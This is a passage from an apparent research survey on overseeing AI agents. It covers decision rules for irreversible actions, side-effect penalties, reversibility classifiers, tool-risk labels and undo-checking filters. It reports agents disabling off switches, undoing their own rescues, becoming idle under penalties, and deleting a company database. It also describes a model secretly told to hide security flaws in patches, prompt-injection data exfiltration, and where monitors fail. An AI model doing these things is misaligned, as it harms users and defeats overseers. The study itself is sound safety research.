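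In the payments example, the option value is the 0.326 that the overseer gains from the five checks. Fisher adds that the ability to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting have value only together.

Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only if information will arrive. If the monitor gave warnings equally often in good and bad runs, the odds would stay at 1 to 99 and the overseer should let every run go, even though nobody can recover the payments. Delaying an agent's action for an hour has no option value if nobody reviews it during that hour. Irreversibility can still be a reason for caution without new information, because it makes a mistake worse. But the cost of 50 already includes that, so an overseer who lowers the threshold further because the step is irreversible counts irreversibility twice.

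Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD's example is climate policy, where acting early may commit money that can't be recovered, while delay may allow irreversible warming. The payments run that can do harm between checks has the same structure, and the harm from waiting can outweigh the value of learning more.

### Epstein's exceptions

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether the prospect of better information always makes people more careful about irreversible decisions. It does when the decision is all-or-nothing, as it is in the payments run. If waiting is the best choice when the later information will be poor, it is still the best choice when the information will be better, because the value of taking the irreversible step stays the same and the value of waiting can only rise.

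The answer is less simple when the first decision is a matter of degree. Let *x* be the size of that decision. One more unit of *x* adds some amount to the best result the decision-maker can still achieve, and that amount depends on what the decision-maker will believe after the new information arrives. If the amount is a concave function of those beliefs, the prospect of better information lowers the best *x* or leaves it unchanged. If the function is convex, the prospect raises the best *x* or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, the best *x* can rise or fall, depending on the source of the information.

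Epstein's first example of this kind supports caution. A planner decides how much farmland to turn into highways, and the more the planner expects to learn about the value of each, the less farmland they should pave now. But the effect can reverse for someone dividing wealth between spending now and saving. Better information about investment returns may be a reason to save more now, since money already spent can't be invested later. It also makes each pound saved go further, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, savings rise if the saver's relative risk aversion is below 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and fall if it is above 1.

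A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concluded that the cautious effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which is the high-risk-aversion case in Epstein's savings model.

A company with a fixed number of hours for reviewing its agents' work is in a position like the saver's. If a better monitor is due next month, the company could save hours until the monitor can direct reviewers to the right runs, or it could use more hours now because it will need fewer later. The theory doesn't show that saving hours is right in general. But for a single decision to let an agent take an irreversible step, Epstein's simple result applies, and the prospect of better information is never a reason to hurry.

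### Costs, repeated mistakes and unnoticed steps

Real overseers rarely know that harm costs exactly 50 times as much as stopping a good run. Fortunately, the best rule for the payments run changes only when the estimate is far off:

| Cost of harm, if stopping a good run costs 1 | Best rule with five checks |
|---|---|
| **3 to 23** | Stop at three warnings |
| **23 to 208** | Stop at two warnings |
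| **208 to 1,870** | Stop at one warning |
| **Above 1,870** | Stop every run, without checking |

With harm at 50, stopping at two warnings also remains best if anywhere from about 0.5% to 4% of runs are bad. An overseer who knows the costs and probabilities only to within a factor of two would usually still choose the right rule.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single check. As the harm from a mistake grows, the best choice changes from going ahead to checking first and then, if the check is unreliable enough, to declining without a check. In their example, an agent has a shipping address that is sixty days old. It should use the address unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it should not send the valuable item.

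They estimated some of the costs from training tasks on ToolSandbox. Their method cut the cost of checking by 34% compared with a fixed policy that had the same inputs. It still let through every safe action and blocked every action the test counted as harmful. A benchmark can supply thousands of mistakes to learn from, but a company may never have seen its agent cause the harm it most wants to prevent.

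Dependence between the checks is a more serious problem. If the same model performs all five checks and gives the same answer each time, five checks are no better than one, and the expected loss rises from 0.174 back to 0.349. An overseer who treats the checks as independent will also be badly overconfident. After five warnings, they will put the probability of a bad run at 97%, when it is 4.8%. After five clear checks, they will put it at 1 in 1,870, when it is about 1 in 180.

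*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends treating a language model's interactions as a dependent sequence and judging each step against what normally follows the same history. Halme and Koivunen note that Shiryaev's test remains close to the best for many kinds of dependent data when the permitted false-alarm rate is very low. But the overseer still has to know how the data depend on each other, and measuring that takes many past runs, including bad ones, which are rare. It may help more to use checks that fail for different reasons, such as a model that reads the agent's messages and a program that compares the payments with the invoices, than to run the same check again.

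The overseer may also be wrong about where the irreversible step is. Suppose the payments leave after the second check, but the overseer believes they leave after the fifth and waits for two warnings. Three-quarters of the bad runs then cause harm, and the expected loss rises to 0.456, almost as high as if the overseer never stopped a run. An overseer who knew where the step was would stop at the first warning, and the expected loss would be 0.313. PocketOS was in a worse position, since Crane did not know that the token allowed deletions at all. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which agents carried out an irreversible action and only afterwards recognised that they should have declined.

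Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that many digital actions have irreversible effects through law, finance and reputation. A content moderator who removes a post during a political crisis can restore it but can't undo the effects of its removal. An overseer couldn't tell from the delete command whether it would have such effects. Li also claims that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they treat such decisions as one-off calculations. That criticism is fair for a system that ignores what it could still learn, but the recursion minimises an expected cost and still waits when waiting is worthwhile. If an overseer can't tell which step is irreversible, it is better to use the model in which harm can come at any step. In that model, an early warning justifies stopping at a much lower probability.

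## The vase and the conveyor belt: penalties for side effects

An overseer who can't list the irreversible steps may still be able to measure how much each action limits what can be done later. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed several such measures for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They intended the measures as training penalties rather than alarms, subtracting them from the agent's reward so that it would learn to avoid irreversible damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

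A common example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase on the shortest path. If the robot earns reward only for arriving quickly, it will break the vase. The designer can take away points for broken vases, but then has to do the same for lamps, windows and everything else in the room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtracted a general penalty for changing the world:

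total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here *s* is the state after the agent's action, *s′* is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference and β is the weight of the penalty. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the penalty should be large enough that a robot doesn't walk through the vase to save a few seconds.

### Relative reachability with two vases

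The simplest *d* depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states *x*. R(s; x) is the reachability of *x* from *s*, which in the simplest version is the highest probability of ever getting there. A discounted version also counts taking longer to get there as a loss. Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains from canceling losses.

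Suppose a room contains two vases, A and B, and the robot can break them but not repair them. There are four states if we ignore the robot's position. The baseline is the state with both vases intact.

| Current state | Can reach "both intact" | Can reach "only A intact" | Can reach "only B intact" | Can reach "neither intact" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both intact** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
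| **Only A intact** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Only B intact** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Neither intact** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, and breaking the other puts a third state out of reach. In a room with more vases, the penalty after *k* breakages is 1 − 1/2^k. The tenth broken vase adds less than 0.001 to the penalty, and the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

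Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in grid worlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so the simple penalty had no effect and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

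### What to compare the world with

Using the starting state as the baseline caused more trouble, because it also penalizes the agent for changes that the agent did not cause. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square nearby. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

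The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for having saved it. Agents trained with the discounted penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put it back. Agents trained with the undiscounted penalty avoided this "offsetting", because they could reverse the rescue and so incurred no penalty for it.

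The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty then counts each action only once, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just placed on a belt is still intact one step later. The usual correction is to simulate both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing.

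Even with this correction, the stepwise baseline can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent does not reduce its penalty by closing the door behind it.

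The successes in these tests also depended on knowledge a real designer would lack. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included the side effect. The experiments show that a good weight exists, but not how to find it without knowing the harm.

### Random goals and future tasks

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and have nothing to do with the task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of kind *i* that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

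R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 0.6 and 0.8 if the agent does nothing. If breaking a vase makes the first impossible and leaves the second unchanged, the penalty is λ × 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43λ.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In five grid worlds, an agent that planned nine steps ahead with this penalty avoided every side effect. An agent with relative reachability and the inaction baseline failed two of the tests. It disabled its off switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for the first agent's penalty to work, which suggests that the same kinds of damage interfere with many different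 goals.

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want to use the same room for something else later. It adds a reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen later task:

extra reward = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task *i*, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and a small constant before that. V_i(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs *n* steps to complete task *i* from *s*, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. These terms alone would again make the agent take the sushi, since somebody might want it later. The final version therefore adds an imaginary second agent that does nothing during the current task, and replaces *n* with the larger of the two agents' step counts. The real agent then gains nothing by taking sushi that the customer would have eaten anyway.

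The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The last two columns are for a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by wedging boxes against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **For being able to return to the start** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
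| **Future tasks, no baseline** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| **Future tasks with baseline** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| **The same, estimated by a neural network** | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation was already impractical with three boxes and three coins. The second agent also does nothing from the start of the task. This is the same baseline that led earlier agents to put the vase back, and the 2020 tests did not include the vase situation.

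### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie among these targets and earn it no points. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent, so an agent that leaves them undisturbed scores zero.

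A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state worked poorly. When some cells kept producing new life at random, agents tended to destroy those cells, which is another case of interference.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from each situation. In most tasks, it then trained with the penalty for the remaining 3.9 million steps.

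| Task | Side effects, compared with the same agent without a penalty |
|---|---|
| **Create patterns, few green cells** | 28% |
| **Create patterns, many green cells** | 63% |
| **Create patterns, with random new life** | 39% |
| **Remove red cells** | About 75% |

In the task with random new life, the agent also earned 11% more reward with the penalty than without it, but it earned less in the task with many green cells. These results are impressive for a penalty based on one meaningless goal. But the researchers tested the agents on their training levels, and the agents still caused substantial damage. An agent also has to cause some damage in training before it learns to avoid it, which is acceptable in a game but not in a company's live database.

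### From a training penalty to a warning

None of these experiments involved language models, and an overseer today usually works with an agent that someone else trained. The overseer could still compute one of these penalties for each proposed action and stop the run if the penalty is too high. To do this, the overseer needs to know the state that the action would produce and the state that would exist without it, and to estimate what remains possible from each.

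Penalties for side effects can be hard to compute. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, and just twenty files that can each be present or deleted give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only a few value estimates, but learning a single estimate took a million steps of practice even in the SafeLife grid world.

Scores also depend on how the designer divides the world into states. If a vase can only be intact or broken, breaking it puts half the states out of reach. If the designer instead counts nine arrangements of the broken pieces as separate states, and the robot can rearrange the pieces, breaking the vase puts only one state in ten out of reach. A threshold chosen in one environment therefore means little in another. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that human feedback could supply weights for the states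 people care about. This would help, but it would also bring back some of the work the method was meant to avoid.

For email, the count of states can be a poor measure of harm. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. A monitor that compares mailboxes would rate sending the email as a smaller change than deleting a folder of spam.

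A monitor based only on the penalty also can't distinguish breaking eggs for an omelette from needlessly breaking a vase. During training, the reward for the omelette offsets the penalty for the eggs. Without that reward, the monitor will raise a false alarm whenever the task itself requires something irreversible, such as sending invoices.

The stepwise baseline is particularly unsuitable for a warning. In the open door example, the score would be high when the agent opened the door and then fall to zero, although someone could still save the vase by closing the door. The alarm can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose an agent deletes a thousand customer records one at a time, the score is the share of records lost, and the alarm goes off above 0.01. Each deletion scores 0.001 against the step before, so the alarm never goes off, and every record is lost. If the score were measured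 against the state at the start of the run, the alarm would go off at the eleventh deletion, with 989 records left.

Offsetting matters less here, because the agent did not train on the score and gains nothing by lowering it. After a few hours, though, colleagues or customers will have caused some of the differences, and the monitor has to separate those from the agent's. Adding up the stepwise scores avoids this problem, but then long runs that make many harmless changes will also set off the alarm.

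### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents. They replace the value estimates with any set of scores q_i, such as ratings by smaller language models. At each step *t* the agent proposes several actions, including a cautious baseline action a₀, and the system chooses the one with the highest

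U(s, a) − λ_t × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own rating of the action. After the action, somebody or something reports the loss ℓ_t, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, or a value in between. The weight then changes:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to cancel the increase from one harmful action.

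Let λ̄ be a weight high enough to make the system choose the baseline action in every situation. If the baseline action is always harmless, the weight can't rise more than one adjustment above λ̄, which limits how many harmful actions there can be. After step *t*, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. If λ̄ is 3 and the weight starts at 0, the numbers above give a limit of 16% after a hundred actions and about 6% after a thousand. The guarantee also requires every alternative's scores to differ at least slightly from the baseline action's, since otherwise no weight could rule that alternative out.

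Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, one each with a short, medium and long work budget. In half the cases, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the patch with the longest budget. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each patch ten times, each time with only four random files from the project for context. The patch with the shortest budget served as the baseline.

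| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the shortest budget** | 0% | 12.0% |
| **Target of 5%** | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| **Target of 20%** | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| **Always the longest budget** | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system came close to its targets, but it is less clear that the ratings helped. Someone who ignored the ratings and used the longest-budget patch for a random one in eleven bugs, and the shortest-budget patch for the rest, would also expect 5% flawed patches. They would solve about 13.5% of the bugs, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the system did. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the adjustment rule, but it only weakly supports the idea that the reviewers could recognise the flaws.

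The ratings appear to have helped more in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical choices. In one game, with a target of 10%, the agent made unethical choices 10.9% of the time and earned 49 points. Without a penalty, it made them 21.5% of the time and earned 54. Always choosing the least unethical action earned 35. The problem was easier here, though, because a model that counted violations had already picked the safest action as the baseline.

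A more basic limitation for irreversible actions is that the weight rises only after someone has observed harm, so the method would not have helped prevent a first deletion like the one at PocketOS. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Their rule fits an agent that makes many small mistakes, each of which someone soon notices.

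### The safest score for doing nothing

The main objection to all these penalties is that an agent can often avoid them by doing nothing. In the 2019 grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of exactly λ, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough λ stopped moving.

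Doing nothing can also be harmful. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a driving agent with a stepwise baseline might let go of the wheel, because that counts as doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work, which errs on the side of caution. But when conditions change, a fixed weight can be too high at some times and too low at others. Overman and Bayati illustrate this with an agent that crosses a grid that is full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. With a fixed weight, the agent stood still for up to 33 of 70 steps in winter, while the version with an adjustable weight waited for at most 12 and visited almost twice as many squares. The adjustable version did less harm in summer, more in winter, and slightly more in total, but it got more done at about the same rate of harmful steps.

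Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found that training a language-model agent on a penalty alone reduced its task success to zero in every repeat. They recommend keeping the reward for success and penalising only specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress. They also reward the agent for taking the required precaution and show it a few examples of doing so. On TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line, this method cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. It solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the method, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty would hinder a more capable agent.

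This is a good answer to the problem of inaction, but it requires a list of forbidden actions. A program can recognise a listed action, such as a command that deletes a database, but the penalties of 2018 to 2020 were meant to discourage damage that nobody had thought to list.

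## Robots that reset themselves and tools with labels: measuring whether an action can be undone

If an overseer could tell before each action whether anyone could undo it, they would not have to foresee every kind of damage. Recoverability is how fully and how easily someone can restore the earlier state after an action. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers working on robots and games tried to calculate recoverability or have the agent learn it from experience. Recent work on language-model agents relies more on people to record it for each tool.

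### A rover that keeps its way home

Many learning methods assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption, known as ergodicity, fails for a helicopter that has crashed. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore required a robot to keep a way home. Suppose an operator recalls the robot at a random time *T*. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, is δ-safe if

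P(the robot gets home after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

They tested this on a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could roll down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Messages from Earth take over 16 minutes, so it had to decide on its own which slopes to avoid. An explorer that ignored whether it could get back soon got stuck in a crater. Compared with that explorer, the rover removed more than twice as much of the uncertainty in its map with δ set to 0.98, and about eleven times as much with δ set to 0.70.

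Two of their examples apply beyond Mars. In the first, the same action in the same state can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, because the danger depends on what the robot does afterwards. In the second, the robot knows that exactly one of two paths leads home, but not which, so setting out is unsafe even though a way back certainly exists. A company has the same problem if it knows that one of its two backups is good, but not which, and has time to restore only one.

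### Leave No Trace

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs explicit beliefs about how the world behaves, and it handled only fairly small grids. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the robot learn the way back instead. A robot that learns by trial and error repeats its task many times, and somebody usually has to put everything back after each attempt. They gave the robot a forward policy, which learns the task, and a reset policy, which learns to return to the start. Training then goes as follows:

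1. The forward policy proposes an action *a* in state *s*.
2. The reset policy's value function, Q_reset(s, a), estimates how well the reset policy could get back after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this is the probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate falls below a threshold, Q_min, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise the robot goes ahead and the forward policy learns from the result.
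4. At the end of each attempt, the reset policy tries to return to the start and learns from the result.
5. If it fails *N* times in a row, a person resets the robot by hand.

In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned a little more slowly than with ordinary training, but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and ended up running better because it spent less time stranded at the bottom.

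The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained up to 50 value functions from different random starting points and compared them. Suppose three of them estimate the chance of getting back at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and Q_min is 0.5. A rule that averages the estimates lets the robot continue, but a rule that stops it if any estimate is low does not. In the grid world, the agent explored efficiently only under a rule that stopped it when every estimate was low. In the robot simulations, the choice of rule made little difference, but with just one value function, the arm failed to learn its task and still needed many manual resets.

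The method can mislead in unfamiliar situations. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. That is acceptable when the robot knocks a puck onto the floor, but not when an agent deletes a company's database. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block out of reach.

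Q_reset can also err in the other direction. A low value means that the current reset policy can't yet return the robot to its starting state, although a better one might. As the reset policy improves, the same threshold allows actions it would have blocked earlier. Q_reset therefore depends on the reset policy's skill as well as on the action itself.

### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a signal of irreversibility that needs no reset policy. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains it with a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. In recordings of the glass, the intact glass on the table always comes before the pieces on the floor. The ball bounces back up, so "on the table" comes after "on the floor" about as often as before it. The quantity to estimate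 is

ψ(A, B) = P(A comes before B, given that both occur)

It is 1 for the glass and 0.5 for the ball. The algorithm estimates it without anyone labelling an action as reversible:

1. Collect recordings of an agent acting in its environment.
2. Pick pairs of observations that lie within a fixed number of steps of each other, and shuffle each pair.
3. Train a neural network to tell which observation came first.
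4. When the agent is about to go from A to B, treat the step as irreversible if the network's confidence that A comes first is above a threshold β.
5. Either subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for such a step, or reject the action and have the agent choose again.

In a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, an agent that moved at random, with a filter rejecting actions at a threshold of β = 0.4, kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Standard learning agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. Since reversible steps score about 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 lets through only steps that look more like going back in time than forward. For a falling pole, that means pushing it upright again. This filter would be a poor choice for an agent that has to complete a task.

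The penalty suits tasks that require some irreversible steps, such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck in corners. About 1% of actions are irreversible, but roughly half the levels can't be solved without taking one. An agent trained with the penalty got stuck less often than the same agent without it, and still solved nearly all the levels.

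The order of events can be misleading when an agent does two things in the same order only out of habit. If an agent always reads a settings file before it opens a calendar, the network will predict that order with high confidence, although the agent could read the file again. The problem would be worse with a language-model agent, because its prefix only gets longer. A network that compared whole prefixes could order them perfectly by length and would treat every action as irreversible. Snapshots of the machine would be better, but they still contain clocks and growing log files, which also reveal the order.

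A network can also make the opposite mistake. If an agent sends an email and then deletes it from the sent folder, the mailbox looks as it did before, so a network that sees only the mailbox could classify sending as reversible.

Actions that take many steps to undo also cause problems. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push in Sokoban that takes at least 17 moves to undo. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the fixed window hides longer return paths and that the single threshold needs adjusting for each new environment. It replaces the network with a running estimate of whether the agent gets back within *K* steps. The later use most relevant to an overseer is in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which trains a classifier to detect when a robot is in an irreversible state and so needs a person's help.

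### Labels for 536 tools

Language-model agents usually act through tools that have names and documentation, so people can classify them before an agent uses them. Waghmare and Sufi did this for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. They drafted the classes with AI assistance.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
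|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act alone | 333 |
| **R1, restorable** | Writing back the saved earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| **R2, compensable** | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| **R4, irreversible** | No recovery is possible | Never act alone | 115 |

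R1 means the earlier state can be restored exactly. This requires that a complete record of that state exists, that whoever is responsible for the action can already write it back without anyone else's help, and that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet only the first requirement. R2 is for compensation, in which a new action, such as a refund, offsets the earlier one without restoring the earlier state.

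The class can depend on the details of a call as well as the tool. A preview of a file edit changes nothing, so it can have a lower class than the edit. When a call has several effects, the most serious one determines the class. An unknown tool counts as R4. Lowering a class needs care because, for example, a database query that starts with the word SELECT normally only reads data but can also call a function that changes some. The software assigned the expected class in all 738 test cases. Waghmare and Sufi had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the test checks whether the software follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

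The protocol already lets tool developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Of the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, 118 got a different class from these marks. The marks can't indicate compensation. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found such marks widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

### Sending data out after reading it

Labels on single tools would not have caught the agent that read customers' records and then emailed them to the team through an outside service, because the danger came from combining the two actions. Waghmare and Sufi handle such combinations with a session rule. Once an agent has read any data, every later call that could send data out counts as R4, unless all its destinations are on an approved list.

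They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in what the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. An attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could tell which action carried it out. They compared the session rule with a simpler rule that asks for approval before anything that changes data.

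| | Session rule | Read/write rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack actions that would have needed approval** | 29 of 29 | 18 of 29 |
| **Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs** | 1,904 | 1,895 |

The session rule caught eleven more attacks than the simpler read/write rule, with nine more requests. It caught all eleven because it treats web retrieval as a possible way to send data out, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The read/write rule allows web retrieval as reading. When the researchers made the session rule do the same, it caught 18 attacks, the same number as the read/write rule. The result is good evidence for watching web requests, but little evidence for the rest of the classification.

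The sample is also small. Even if the 29 attacks were chosen at random, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about one in ten. All the runs came from one old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. And a replay can't show what would have happened after a request for approval, such as whether the person would have refused.

Both rules triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, so the results did not support the hypothesis that the classes would save people from approving harmless actions. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the session rule. Saving a copy before each eligible file change, which makes the change R1, removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

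### How far a reviewer agreed with the labels

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and gave a rating to 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry.

| Class in the registry | Rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R0** | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| **R1** | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| **R2** | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| **R3** | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| **R4** | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |

The reviewed sample includes every R1 tool and heavily overrepresents R2 and R3 tools. If each class's agreement rate held across the registry, about 74% of the labels would match the reviewer's. But almost all of that agreement comes from the two ends of the scale. The reviewer agreed with only one of the 31 labels in R1, the only class that lets an agent change something without asking first.

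This check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. The system got at least one proposal wrong when it classed a browser search tool as R0 and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. The match rate therefore does not measure accuracy. Some of the disagreement comes from a real ambiguity. If changing a calendar entry automatically notifies the guests, the rating under the registry's rules depends only on whether someone can restore the entry, but a reviewer may reasonably also consider that nobody can take back the notification.

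### POLAR: finding the undo before the action

A label asserts that a way back exists without showing what it is. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a filter that has to find the way back before it allows a call. Someone first writes down, for every tool that changes data, which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. Before the agent makes a call, the program reads the current state from the database and looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call. Each step gets a score:

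- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible effect, or one outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the filter blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Taking the minimum ensures that one irreversible step blocks the whole sequence, but it ignores losses that add up. Twenty compensations that each score 0.81 pass, even though the company pays a fee for each one.

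Kang and colleagues tried the filter with six mostly small models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The average task score improved in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task type. On the airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest models scored lower than without the filter. One of those two, gpt-oss-120B, also fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. With that model, the filter blocked returns of delivered goods 150 times and exchanges 103 times. Many of these were probably false alarms, since a customer may well want a return that the agent can't undo, but nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

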